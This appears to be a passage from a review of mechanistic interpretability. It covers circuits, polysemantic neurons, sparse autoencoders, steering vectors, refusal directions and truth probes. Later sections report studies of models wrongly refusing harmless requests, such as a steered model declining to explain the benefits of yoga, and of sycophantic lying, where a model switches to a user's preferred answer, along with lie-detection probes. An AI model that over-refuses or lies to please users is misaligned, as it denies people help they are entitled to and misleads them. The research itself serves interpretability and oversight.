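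Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for alternative circuits on a smaller scale. One question was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. To answer "Scar", the model has to identify Simba as the main character. When Yavuz copied in the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the simpler question of who the main character is, the model answered "Simba" instead. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 and found that a few neurons were often enough to produce this change.

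The full group changed the model's preferred answer on 28 such questions across three small models. On 17 of them, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. These 17 included 13 of the 15 questions where the model only weakly preferred the right answer, but only 4 of the 13 where its preference was strong. Yavuz chose the cutoff between weak and strong after seeing some of the data, so the pattern is tentative. It suggests that some of the apparent multiplicity comes from answers that almost any intervention would change.

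### What overlap and transfer can show

High overlap between circuits can also mislead. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits for six tasks in five models. Circuits that two search methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while circuits that one method found for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. These circuits consisted of whole attention heads and MLP layers, and all of them contained mostly the same MLP layers. Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific to their task, but few neurons recurred from one prompt to the next.

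How much two circuits overlap depends on the search method and the size of the parts as well as on the mechanism. Testing whether a circuit found in one context also works in another gives better evidence, because it measures behaviour. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studies how a number in the prompt pulls a model's estimate towards it. The circuits for low and high numbers overlapped only moderately, but each recovered 93–98% of the effect in the other condition.

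The strongest evidence that two mechanisms differ is still that each circuit is faithful on its own prompts but fails on the other's, as happens in the two-rule transformers. If only one circuit fails to transfer, the search may simply have missed edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues explain the gap between rare and common words this way, because the circuits for rare words were larger and contained most of the edges in the others. On subject-verb agreement, where circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, the gap reversed in four of the five models.

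Successful transfer can also be misleading. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero while a model answered questions about capital cities. This reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, and by 24% on new questions. But replacing the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the neurons had nearly the same values on every question. The effect of zeroing them transferred because the model always depends on them being at roughly that level, and there was no sign that they carried information about any particular capital.

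### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Explanations that differ only in their level of detail need not conflict. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that one circuit allows several interpretations because it can be described at different levels of detail. Méloux, Portet and colleagues looked for explanations that do conflict, but they question whether even those are a problem. If researchers only want to predict or control a model, any explanation that lets them do so might be enough. They compare such explanations to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe motion in different terms but predict the same results.

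Two circuits can lead to the same predictions about ordinary prompts but different predictions about interventions. If either of two routes can produce a behaviour, a circuit with only one of them is faithful, but someone who relied on it to disable the behaviour would remove that route and fail. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues show that only one explanation remains in this case if it must also predict the effects of changing single components. Better prediction can therefore bring researchers closer to a unique explanation.

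Uniqueness matters more when an explanation serves as a record of how a system works. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. Mahale converted each IOI circuit into a standard statement of which layers contribute most and how large the circuit is. In the most common statement, produced by 41% of the usable settings, the early layers contributed most. In the next most common, produced by 28%, the late layers did. Even among pairs of circuits of equal size, 27% differed in which layers contributed most. Mahale proposes that a provider should file such a statement only if at least 80% of defensible settings lead to it, and no statement in the study met that standard.

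## Does a feature mean and do the same thing in every context?

Two circuits can share a component that works differently in each. In GPT-2 small, for example, one attention head moves the recipient's name to the output whichever name comes first, but it responds to different signals in the two cases. A feature may also respond to the same thing in every context but affect the output differently. Researchers therefore need separate evidence for what activates a feature and for what changing it does.

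*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, gives the example of a neuron for the concept of blue. To count as one, the neuron must be strongly active on the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and manipulating it must move the model's output towards or away from blue things. The risk direction f in toy model C can meet the first requirement but not the second, because it may rise on legal prompts, where changing it doesn't affect the output.

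### Neurons with several meanings

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several properties that seem unrelated. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model from 2014, that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. If removing a neuron like that changed a behaviour, a researcher still wouldn't know which of its meanings was responsible. A researcher who tested the language model's neuron only on English dialogue might learn nothing about its role in Korean text.

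The usual explanation is superposition, which *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes as a network representing more features than it has neurons, along directions that are nearly perpendicular. Each feature must be sparse, meaning that it is absent from most inputs. As a crude example, three features can share two neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

feature 1 = (1, 0), feature 2 = (−0.5, 0.87), feature 3 = (−0.5, −0.87).

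When only feature 1 is present, the activation is (1, 0), and the readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. If later layers ignore negative readings, they respond to feature 1 alone. When features 1 and 2 are present together, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and the readings for both are only 0.5. This matters little if the features rarely appear together. If each appears independently in 1% of inputs, both appear in one input in 10,000.

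Superposition can therefore make a feature's reading depend on context even when the feature hasn't changed. Feature 1's reading is halved when feature 2 is also present, even though feature 1 is still fully present. Steering along feature 1 also lowers the readings of the other two features.

But neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that rotating a set of perpendicular features can make neurons polysemantic. For instance, if two features lie along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), both neurons respond to both features. A researcher who looked at directions instead of neurons could still read each feature without interference from the other. Polysemantic neurons also appear in models that have capacity to spare. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* adds that neurons could also be polysemantic because the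 model represents a feature non-linearly, or because it builds representations out of parts that don't correspond to separate features.

Some neurons look polysemantic only because they respond to a word with two meanings. If a neuron fires on "bank" in a sentence about lenders and in one about a riverside, standard measures count this as two concepts sharing a neuron. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) separated the effect of the word from the effect of its meaning by varying whether two uses shared a word and whether they shared a meaning. The same word with different meanings produced more overlap than different words with the same meaning, in models of 110 million to 70 billion parameters. Much of what looks like compression of unrelated concepts may therefore be detection of a single word.

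The confusion also affects interventions. Ait Hou and Hwa traced it to at most 1% of activation dimensions. Filtering out this word-form signal made edits to a model's knowledge more selective, so the signal had been causing edits to have unintended effects.

### Latents that split and latents with gaps

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to separate features that share neurons, but the features SAEs learn can also be misleading. Ait Hou and Hwa found that 18–36% of SAE features blended different senses of a word. The way SAEs divide up a concept causes other problems.

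A sparse autoencoder can split one feature into several narrower latents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into separate latents for commas, periods and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general. The general category may be what matters for the model's behaviour. Larger dictionaries often split features further. Conversely, properties that frequently occur together sometimes end up in one latent.

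*A is for Absorption* (2024) measured splitting in Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. It trained probes to identify a word's first letter from a limited number of latents, and counted a feature as split if allowing one more latent sharply improved the probe's F1 score. This score combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its detections that are correct. Going from one latent to two raised the score sharply for words beginning with L but barely changed it for N. Splitting was more common in sparser SAEs, which use fewer latents at a time.

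The same work describes absorption, in which a general latent does not activate on inputs where a narrower one activates in its place. The training objective encourages this. Let **p** and **q** be perpendicular unit vectors, where **p** is the direction for "begins with S" and **q** is the direction for "snake". On the word "snake", the activation is **p** + **q**.

| Dictionary | Latents active on "snake" | Total strength |
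|---|---|---|
| One latent along **p**, one along **q** | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| One latent along **p**, one along **p** + **q** (rescaled to length 1) | 1 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries rebuild the activation perfectly. But SAE training encourages sparsity by penalising either the number of active latents or their total strength, and the second dictionary has a lower penalty by both measures. It still has a latent that fires on "sun" and "spoon" and looks like a detector for the letter S. That latent does not fire on "snake", even though the model represents the word's first letter in the usual way.

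Removing the S latent would stop the model from spelling "sun" but not "snake". In this example, the difference comes entirely from the dictionary, and removing **p** from the activations themselves would affect both words. A researcher who saw only the first result might wrongly infer that the model has two spelling mechanisms. *A is for Absorption* reports that wider and sparser SAEs have more absorption, so a larger dictionary does not solve the problem.

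*HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" for nearly the reverse, where a dictionary has one latent for a family such as fruit instead of separate latents for apple, banana and pear. It calculates when this is the cheaper option. Suppose k members of the family are active, each with a detail of its own of size α. A single shared latent incurs the sparsity penalty λ once but loses all the details, for a squared error of kα². Separate latents lose nothing but incur the penalty k times. The shared latent is cheaper when λ is greater than

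λ_c = α²k/(k − 1).

If two fruits are active and α is 0.5, the threshold is 0.25 × 2/1 = 0.5. With five fruits, it is about 0.31. So whether an SAE contains one latent for fruit or several narrower ones depends partly on a penalty the researcher chose. This is another reason not to treat the number of latents as the number of causes.

### Is the cat-and-car neuron a V-shape detector?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in his essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" that most neurons had a single meaning all along. He had co-written the 2020 paper that presented the cat-and-car neuron as a clear example of polysemanticity. The essay, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *I Can See Everything*, reinterprets that neuron as a detector of V shapes.

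A cat's face and the front of a car both have a pointed, V-shaped outline. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron that responds to both also fires on fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail. Cammarata found more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose or shape shared by different kinds of object.

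Earlier researchers had looked for a concept common to cats and cars and concluded that there was none. The explainer *What are polysemantic neurons* says that a neuron detecting "sleekness" should also respond to snakes and ferrets, but that experiments had found responses only to cats and cars. Such a test can rule out sleekness, but not a property that nobody has thought of. The old description may still be partly right. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

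Cammarata attributes much of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects as training proceeds. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Recursive generalisation groups things because they are similar, unlike superposition, which would group unrelated things because they rarely occur together.

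Some neurons that seem to have several unrelated meanings turn out, on closer inspection, to have one. Cammarata found a neuron in a frontier language model that fired mostly on "pr" but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses, he found that they contained "pr" words, and translating the Bengali gave a similar result.

Cammarata also ran a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. The audit counted the positive and negative ends of each neuron's activity as separate "poles". He estimates that about 90% of the poles do mainly one thing, apart from minor offshoots, and roughly 7% do two related things. He could not yet explain the other 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

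These figures are much higher than earlier ones. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Mowshowitz warns against treating the rise from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like improvement. The 90% comes from a different model, and even for GPT-2 XL the tools and the definition of a readable neuron have changed. The 70% estimate depends far more on what counts as one meaning than on sampling error, which is about four percentage points either way for a random sample of 500.

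### What counts as one meaning?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's essay is too loose about what counts as a neuron with a single meaning, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. According to IBTimes UK, he considers the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

With enough ingenuity, people can find something in common between almost any set of things. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay sympathetic to Cammarata, describes a hypothetical neuron that fires on red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, which seem unrelated but are all manufactured in Italy. This might be the right explanation, or it might just be a clever description of a random list. To find out, a researcher could test whether the neuron fires on Italian products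 that weren't on the list but not on sports cars from other countries, as it should if the explanation is right.

The V-shape label does well on this kind of test because it covers pool tables and excludes snails. The "iy" neuron is harder to describe with one label. The label "the letters iy" misses the neuron's response to "do it yourself", and "home improvement" misses its response to other words containing "iy". A label that covers everything would have to be "the letters iy, or the idea of DIY". That label resembles the invented variable r, which made two causes look like one by standing for f on medical prompts and k on legal ones.

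Cammarata replies that a neuron with two or three related meanings should count as one neuron with grouped meanings, because the network processes them similarly. This claim is about the neuron's effects on later layers, so researchers could test it by increasing the neuron's activity by the same amount in both kinds of text. The grouping would be justified if the effect on later layers were the same. But if the increase promoted words about repairs in one kind of text and words with similar spelling in the other, the neuron would have two separate functions.

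A label based only on the inputs that activate a neuron cannot show whether the neuron means and does the same thing in every context. Cammarata makes a similar point in a passage that Hyperdimensional quotes, saying he now thinks of neurons less as nouns and more as "control flow". On this view, it is better to ask what a neuron lets through and what it blocks.

### Steering that works backwards

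Steering experiments test what a feature does, but researchers usually report an average over many prompts. Suppose they measure the intended answer's score minus the alternative's, and two steering vectors change this difference on ten prompts as follows.

| | Vector X | Vector Y |
|---|---|---|
| Change on each of seven prompts | +1.1 | +2 |
| Change on each of the other three | +1.1 | −1 |
| Average change | +1.1 | +1.1 |

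The two vectors have the same average effect, since (7 × 2 − 3 × 1)/10 = 1.1, but the average doesn't show that vector Y moves three prompts in the wrong direction, or how many answers each vector would change. If all ten prompts started at −1.5, vector X would change none of the answers and vector Y would change seven. If they all started at +0.5, X would leave every answer correct, while Y would make three of them wrong.

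Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found this kind of variation in real models. They varied the strength of each vector and measured how quickly the score difference rose or fell on each input. The effect of a single vector differed greatly between inputs, and on some inputs it was the opposite of what was intended. Vectors often still worked when prompts were reworded, but for several behaviours reasonable changes to the prompt made them fail. The models are now old, so these results are better evidence that reversals can occur than of how often they occur in current systems.

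A reversal can have different explanations, one of which is an interaction between f and another signal, g. In model B the warning is 2fg, so raising f by 1 changes it by 2g. If g were 1 on seven prompts and −0.5 on three, perhaps because those three asked for satire, the changes would be +2 and −1, as they were for vector Y. The behaviour would depend on f on all ten prompts, but the sign of g would determine whether raising f increased or decreased the warning.

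Another explanation is that the vector contains something irrelevant. Tan and colleagues found that the effect depended partly on superficial properties of the answer, such as whether the intended option was labelled A or B. Suppose a vector raises the difference by 0.5 on every prompt but also favours whichever answer is labelled A, which adds 1.5 when the intended answer is A and subtracts 1.5 when it is B. If the intended answer is A on seven prompts and B on three, the difference again changes by +2 on seven prompts and −1 on three.

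Swapping the labels would distinguish the two explanations. If the vector favours the letter A, the three reversed prompts should move in the intended direction. If g is responsible, they should still move backwards. The reversal would be evidence about how the model produces the behaviour only if g is responsible.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors* (February 2026) examines geometric signs of which behaviours will be hard to steer. Steering is more reliable when the activation differences that are averaged to make the steering vector point in similar directions, as measured by cosine similarity. It is also more reliable when activations with and without the behaviour are further apart along the steering direction.

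The study attributes unreliable steering to behaviours that a single straight direction represents poorly. This is some evidence against a single-cause account of those behaviours, but it isn't conclusive, because differences between activations can also scatter when the example prompts vary in topic or wording. Both signs describe a whole set of examples, so they can help predict that a behaviour will be hard to steer, but they don't identify the prompts on which steering will backfire.

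The same study found that vectors obtained from differently worded training prompts pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. So finding several effective directions, like finding several working circuits, doesn't imply that there are several mechanisms.

### Readable parts and whole behaviours

Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, the behaviours they produce together might be hard to predict. In an example from Nanda, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. He worries that researchers can understand some of what a neuron does but will find it hard to guarantee a complete picture. There are also a great many interactions to check, since GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs, not counting larger groups.

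Cammarata is more optimistic because researchers don't have to test every combination blindly. Each neuron they understand limits the plausible explanations of the neurons connected to it, as each solved clue does in a crossword. He expects this to help most in large models, whose neurons are narrower and easier to recognise. He suggests that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about most. He also raises the idea that this approach might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls it highly speculative.

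However, if neurons are narrow, a single neuron is less likely to explain a broad behaviour. One neuron Cammarata describes tracks the feeling of righteousness when a bargain turns out to work better than an expensive alternative. A model with neurons that specific would probably need many of them to flatter users about both poems and business plans. Cammarata considers deception a useful starting point for research, but thinks it too is probably made up of smaller parts that matter for safety.

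A neuron can also have one clear meaning because it works in only one context. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) found that many specialised neurons in simple trained networks fired mainly on a single cluster of similar inputs. Each of these neurons is easy to describe but doesn't explain what the network does on other clusters.

The labels of arithmetic neurons in Llama-3-8B only partly explain the model's behaviour. When Nikankin and colleagues removed the neurons for one rule, the labels correctly predicted which prompts the model would do worse on. The labels could not predict that most of its answers would still be right, because that depended on the other rules that applied to the same prompts.

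## Is refusal controlled by a single direction?

Refusal is the best-known example of a behaviour attributed to a single cause. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that in each of 13 open chat models, a single direction controlled whether the model refused. This direction is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones. When they added it to Gemma 7B's activations, the model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

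One of the two sets of requests was harmful, and the models refused nearly all of it, so the direction could represent harm, refusal or a mixture of the two. Chatbots also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm, such as not knowing the answer or not being able to tell what the user wants. Later studies examined both issues, and whether other directions also worked.

### Cones of refusal directions

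Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, trained vectors directly for their effect on refusal instead of averaging activations. They then looked for whole regions of activation space in which every direction had this effect. The regions are cones, made up of all the vectors

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ,

where the b's are vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another and the λ's are zero or positive, but not all zero. With two dimensions, the cone is a quarter of a plane. Negative λ's are excluded because the reverse of a refusal direction would work against refusal.

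*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* found cones of refusal directions, with up to five dimensions, in every model it tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. In cones with more dimensions, more of the sampled directions controlled refusal poorly. Larger Qwen models supported more dimensions than smaller ones.

A single mechanism could produce a whole cone of directions that induce refusal. Suppose refusal depends only on the activation's component along one direction, (0.71, 0.71), in the middle of a two-dimensional cone. The edges of the cone, (1, 0) and (0, 1), each have a component of 0.71 along that direction, and every unit vector between them has a larger one. Adding any vector from the cone would therefore make refusal more likely. In a five-dimensional cone, the component at the edges would be only 0.45, so the same mechanism would also explain why some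 directions weaken as cones gain dimensions.

Wollschläger and colleagues also tested whether different refusal directions act independently. Perpendicular directions can still affect each other through later layers. Suppose an activation has a reading of 3 along v and 2 along a perpendicular direction r, and a later layer adds half of v's reading to r. The reading along r then rises to 3.5, but if v is removed first, it stays at 2. In real models, removing either the averaged refusal direction or a refusal direction perpendicular to it weakened the other in later layers.

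Wollschläger and colleagues therefore propose a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one doesn't change the activations' cosine similarity with the other at any layer considered. When they trained with this condition, they found several directions that barely affected one another but still influenced refusal, though each additional direction had less effect. They conclude that refusal has several independent mechanisms. However, two directions can leave each other unchanged and still feed into the same later step. Wollschläger and colleagues also trained all the directions towards the same target responses, which they acknowledge may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

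### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared refusals made for different reasons. They collected 11 sets of prompts that a model should decline or not simply answer. Some prompts asked for hate speech or help with crimes. Others were incomplete, required abilities the model lacks, or treated it as a person. For each set, the researchers computed a direction by subtracting the average activation on benign prompts from the average activation on that set.

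The cosines between these directions in Gemma-2-9B were typically 0.4 to 0.6 but ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. Hate speech and crime had the most similar directions. Directions computed from different samples of the same kind had average cosines above 0.95, so sampling error does not explain the differences.

The researchers then strengthened each direction in Gemma, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. They used 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each group. In Gemma, every direction raised the refusal rate to at least 92% in both groups. Most directions had similar effects in the other two models. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which raised the refusal rate for harmful prompts to only 65% in Llama and did not raise refusals in Qwen.

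Some of this similarity arises because the directions' effects can differ little once the model refuses almost everything. At a lower strength in Gemma, the direction for crime made the model refuse every benign prompt, while the direction for incomplete requests made it refuse 47%. Joad and colleagues accept that the directions remain distinguishable at moderate strength, but point out that strengthening any of them increases refusals of harmful and benign prompts together.

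The directions differed more in how the models refused. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the direction for incomplete requests replied that the question made no sense. A model steered along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person replied that it was an AI and could not act in the real world. The table shows the most common type of response for four directions, with its share of 25 responses.

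| Direction computed from | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests treating the model as a person | Inability, 100% | Safety, 48% | Safety, 64% |
| Incomplete requests | Unclear request, 76% | Unclear request, 60% | No refusal, 60% |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | Inability, 100% | Unclear request, 40% | Inability, 84% |
| Hate speech | Safety, 72% | Safety, 88% | Safety, 100% |

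The match between direction and style is clear in Gemma but much weaker in Llama. Joad and colleagues checked whether the directions reflected the topics of the prompts. They rewrote the prompts to invite another kind of refusal on the same topic, computed new directions and steered Gemma with them. When they turned safety prompts into requests for impossible abilities, refusals citing inability rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewrites added only four to seven refusals of the intended kind, and two added none.

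### One control, many parts

Joad and colleagues examined SAE latents to explain why different directions have such similar effects. For each kind of refusal, they ranked Gemma's 16,384 latents by how much more often each one fired on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones, and kept the top 1,000. About 880 latents appeared in all 11 lists. They describe these as a shared core, with a tail of latents specific to one or a few kinds of refusal, such as refusing to draw a picture or transcribe audio.

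Different directions can have the same effect on refusal if they share a component. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation determines whether the model refuses, and the other two determine which reason it gives. The directions for two kinds of refusal might then be (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is only 0.5, but adding either one raises the first coordinate by the same amount, so the refusal rate rises equally while the wording differs. Either direction would be a good way to control refusal, which Joshi and colleagues call a control handle, without being the whole mechanism.

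The cosines alone are weak evidence for this account, because 10 of the 11 directions used the same pool of benign prompts. Suppose the average activations were (1, 0, 0) for one kind of refusal, (0, 1, 0) for another and (0, 0, 1) for benign prompts. The two refusal averages would have nothing in common, but subtracting the benign average from each gives (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), which also have a cosine of 0.5. The shared part would then be the absence of whatever accompanies a normal answer.

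Steering with latents is better evidence of a common refusal signal. Joad and colleagues averaged the directions of ten top-ranked latents for each kind of refusal. Adding this average generally raised refusals of both harmful and benign prompts, while random latents had much weaker effects. But the experiment didn't test the other latents in the core. A shared latent may also have different meanings in different datasets. When a language model labelled the latents from example prompts, it described one as a response to missing attachments in the combined data, but to requests for malware or private information in the crime data.

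In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced the effects of steering through the later layers. They used three methods to obtain refusal vectors, which had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, and found a circuit for each vector. When two circuits were compared, about 90% of the smaller one was also in the larger. Each circuit also reproduced most of the effect of the other vectors, while random circuits twice as large reproduced less than a tenth. Different vectors can therefore work through the same components. But all the experiments contrasted harmful with harmless requests, so they do not show that refusals made for different reasons share a circuit.

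### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harmfulness from refusal, which the original comparison had combined, by examining harmful requests that models had answered and harmless ones that they had refused. At the end of the user's request, the activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, but just before the reply they grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse.

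Zhao and colleagues computed one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Adding either one could make a model refuse harmless requests, but in Llama 2 the cosine between them was only about 0.1. To distinguish their effects, the researchers asked the models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no, so that judging a request harmful required an agreeable answer. On harmless requests, strengthening the harmfulness direction began to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

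This shows that the harmfulness direction does more than produce refusals. It is less conclusive about the refusal direction, which may favour the word "No" strongly enough to hide a change in the model's judgement. Separately, Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal alone to correctly classify 79% to 100% of the wrongly refused requests as harmless, depending on the model. The model's mistake in these cases therefore seems to lie more in deciding whether to refuse than in assessing harm.

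Harmfulness directions also varied more between risk categories than refusal directions did. This pattern would fit several harm detectors feeding one decision, which would make refusal a case of toy model A.

It is less clear whether wrongful refusals use the same signal as justified ones. Zhao and colleagues found that activations for the two grouped together just before the reply. But in Gemma, Joad and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 between a direction for wrongly refused benign prompts and one for correctly refused harmful prompts. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that activations for wrongful refusals also vary along more dimensions, so a few directions may not capture them. The extra dimensions could also come from greater variety in the prompts.

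Models may also differ in what information they use to decide whether to refuse. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) swapped parts of OLMo-3's activations between matched requests. Refusal responded to a single direction for harm but hardly at all to other moral content, which did affect the model's moral judgements. A similar test on Llama-3.1-8B suggested that its refusals draw on a broader range of moral content. OLMo-3's refusal direction also had a cosine of only 0.155 with its closest counterpart from before the model was trained to act as an assistant. Most of the direction therefore seems to come from this later training, although the model could already distinguish moral from neutral text.

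### Refusing for reasons other than harm

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared refusals due to missing knowledge with refusals on safety grounds. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts with similar topics and wording. In each set, one prompt called for a knowledge refusal and another for a safety refusal, and each had a counterpart that the model could answer. For example, the first might ask for an invented person's phone number and the second for a real person's private number.

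In six models, the directions for safety refusals and knowledge refusals had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. Probes trained on safety refusals correctly classified 80–86% of the knowledge prompts, but probes trained on knowledge refusals correctly classified only 58–63% of the safety prompts, where guessing would give 50%. The knowledge probes may partly be detecting invented names, which doesn't help them recognise dangerous requests.

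Son and colleagues propose that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. A shared direction promotes words such as "sorry", and signals in the final layers add language about uncertainty or about law and privacy. When the researchers strengthened these final-layer signals, the stated reasons changed to match. This order is plausible for the wording of a refusal, but the model must detect some ground for refusing before it commits. Consistent with this, the difference in probe transfer was present from the early layers.

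A shared direction controls other kinds of refusal less well. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) studied models that refused harmless questions because an instruction told them to refuse everything. They defined steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that can reliably both produce and suppress a behaviour. One direction was enough for refusals of harmful requests, although different methods found different directions that worked about equally well. Even five directions were not enough for refusals caused by the instruction. In general, a direction found for one kind of refusal has been less successful at weakening another kind.

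Wang and colleagues tested only two small models, and they extracted the two sets of directions differently. For safety refusals, they compared harmful and harmless requests. For the other refusals, they compared refusing and cooperative replies to the same harmless question. Some of the difference may therefore come from the method. But a model told to refuse everything may also be using the mechanism it uses to follow any instruction, such as one to answer in French. Its reply would then look like a safety refusal but have a different cause, as with the medical and legal warnings in toy model C.

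## Is there one direction for truth and lying?

Unlike a refusal, a lie can read exactly like an honest answer, so researchers look for an internal signal that shows when a model represents its own statement as false. If one direction carried that signal in every context, a single probe could serve as a general lie detector. Since 2023, researchers have reported some truth directions that work on many kinds of statement and others that fail on new datasets.

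### Probes that transfer and probes that fail

Marks and Tegmark found that a truth direction from one set of simple statements often worked on another. Shared wording does not explain this, according to *How High Is 0.6?* (2026). Probes trained on statements about cities and their negations correctly classified 96% and 99% of negated statements about Spanish vocabulary in two sizes of Llama 2. A classifier given only the words got 50%, which is chance. But a probe trained on "larger than" statements about numbers correctly classified only 7% of "smaller than" statements in the smaller model, and 55% in the larger. Since 7% is far below chance, the smaller model's probe had probably learned to detect whether the first number was larger, which makes a "larger than" statement true and a "smaller than" statement false.

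Probes trained only on affirmative statements also tend to fail on negated ones. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) builds on an explanation by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, who found that truth takes up two dimensions. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Apart from a constant, the activation is

tG + tpP,

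where G is a general truth direction and P is a perpendicular direction whose sign depends on negation. True and false affirmative statements differ along G + P, so a probe trained on them learns that direction. On a true negated statement, the activation is G − P and the probe reads (G + P) · (G − P) = |G|² − |P|². If G and P are equally long, the reading is zero whether the statement is true or false. G alone would work on both kinds of statement, but training on affirmative statements does not isolate it.

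When researchers do isolate a general direction, it can still work after the model is fine-tuned. In *Social Priors* (2026), a direction fitted once in Qwen3-32B separated new true and false statements in 15 fine-tuned versions of the model, with an AUROC of 0.94 to 1.00.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached the opposite conclusion. They trained probes on seven tasks, including trivia, biology questions and mathematical word problems, to predict whether a model's own answer was right. Probes transferred among the trivia tasks but mostly failed to transfer between trivia, biology and mathematics. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. When the researchers limited each probe to as few dimensions as possible, probes for different tasks used almost entirely different dimensions. Neither a probe trained on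 six tasks nor the best weighted sum of the six separate probes worked well on the seventh.

These probes had a different target from Marks and Tegmark's. A model that gets a biology question wrong may not represent its answer as false, so a probe that predicts the error may be detecting the model's uncertainty.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile the two sides. They propose that a model contains truth directions at every level of generality, from those that apply to all domains to those that apply to only one. They collected true and false statements of five kinds: definitional (how many sides a triangle has), empirical (when water boils), logical, fictional (what Frodo carried to Mordor) and ethical.

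Ying and colleagues added two kinds of lying. For sycophantic lying, they asked Llama-3.3-70B a science or mathematics question, then asked it again with a note from a user who had a PhD and preferred a different answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. This test leaves out other forms of sycophancy, such as excessive praise. For expectation-inverted lying, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The researchers counted a true statement as the lie because the user expected falsehoods.

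Every probe scored above 0.95 AUROC on its own domain, and probes for the five kinds of truth worked on one another's domains. The truth probes scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying. Transfer from lying to truth was also poor. The probe for expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, so it tended to rank statements backwards. But a single probe trained on all the domains did about as well on each as the best specialised probe.

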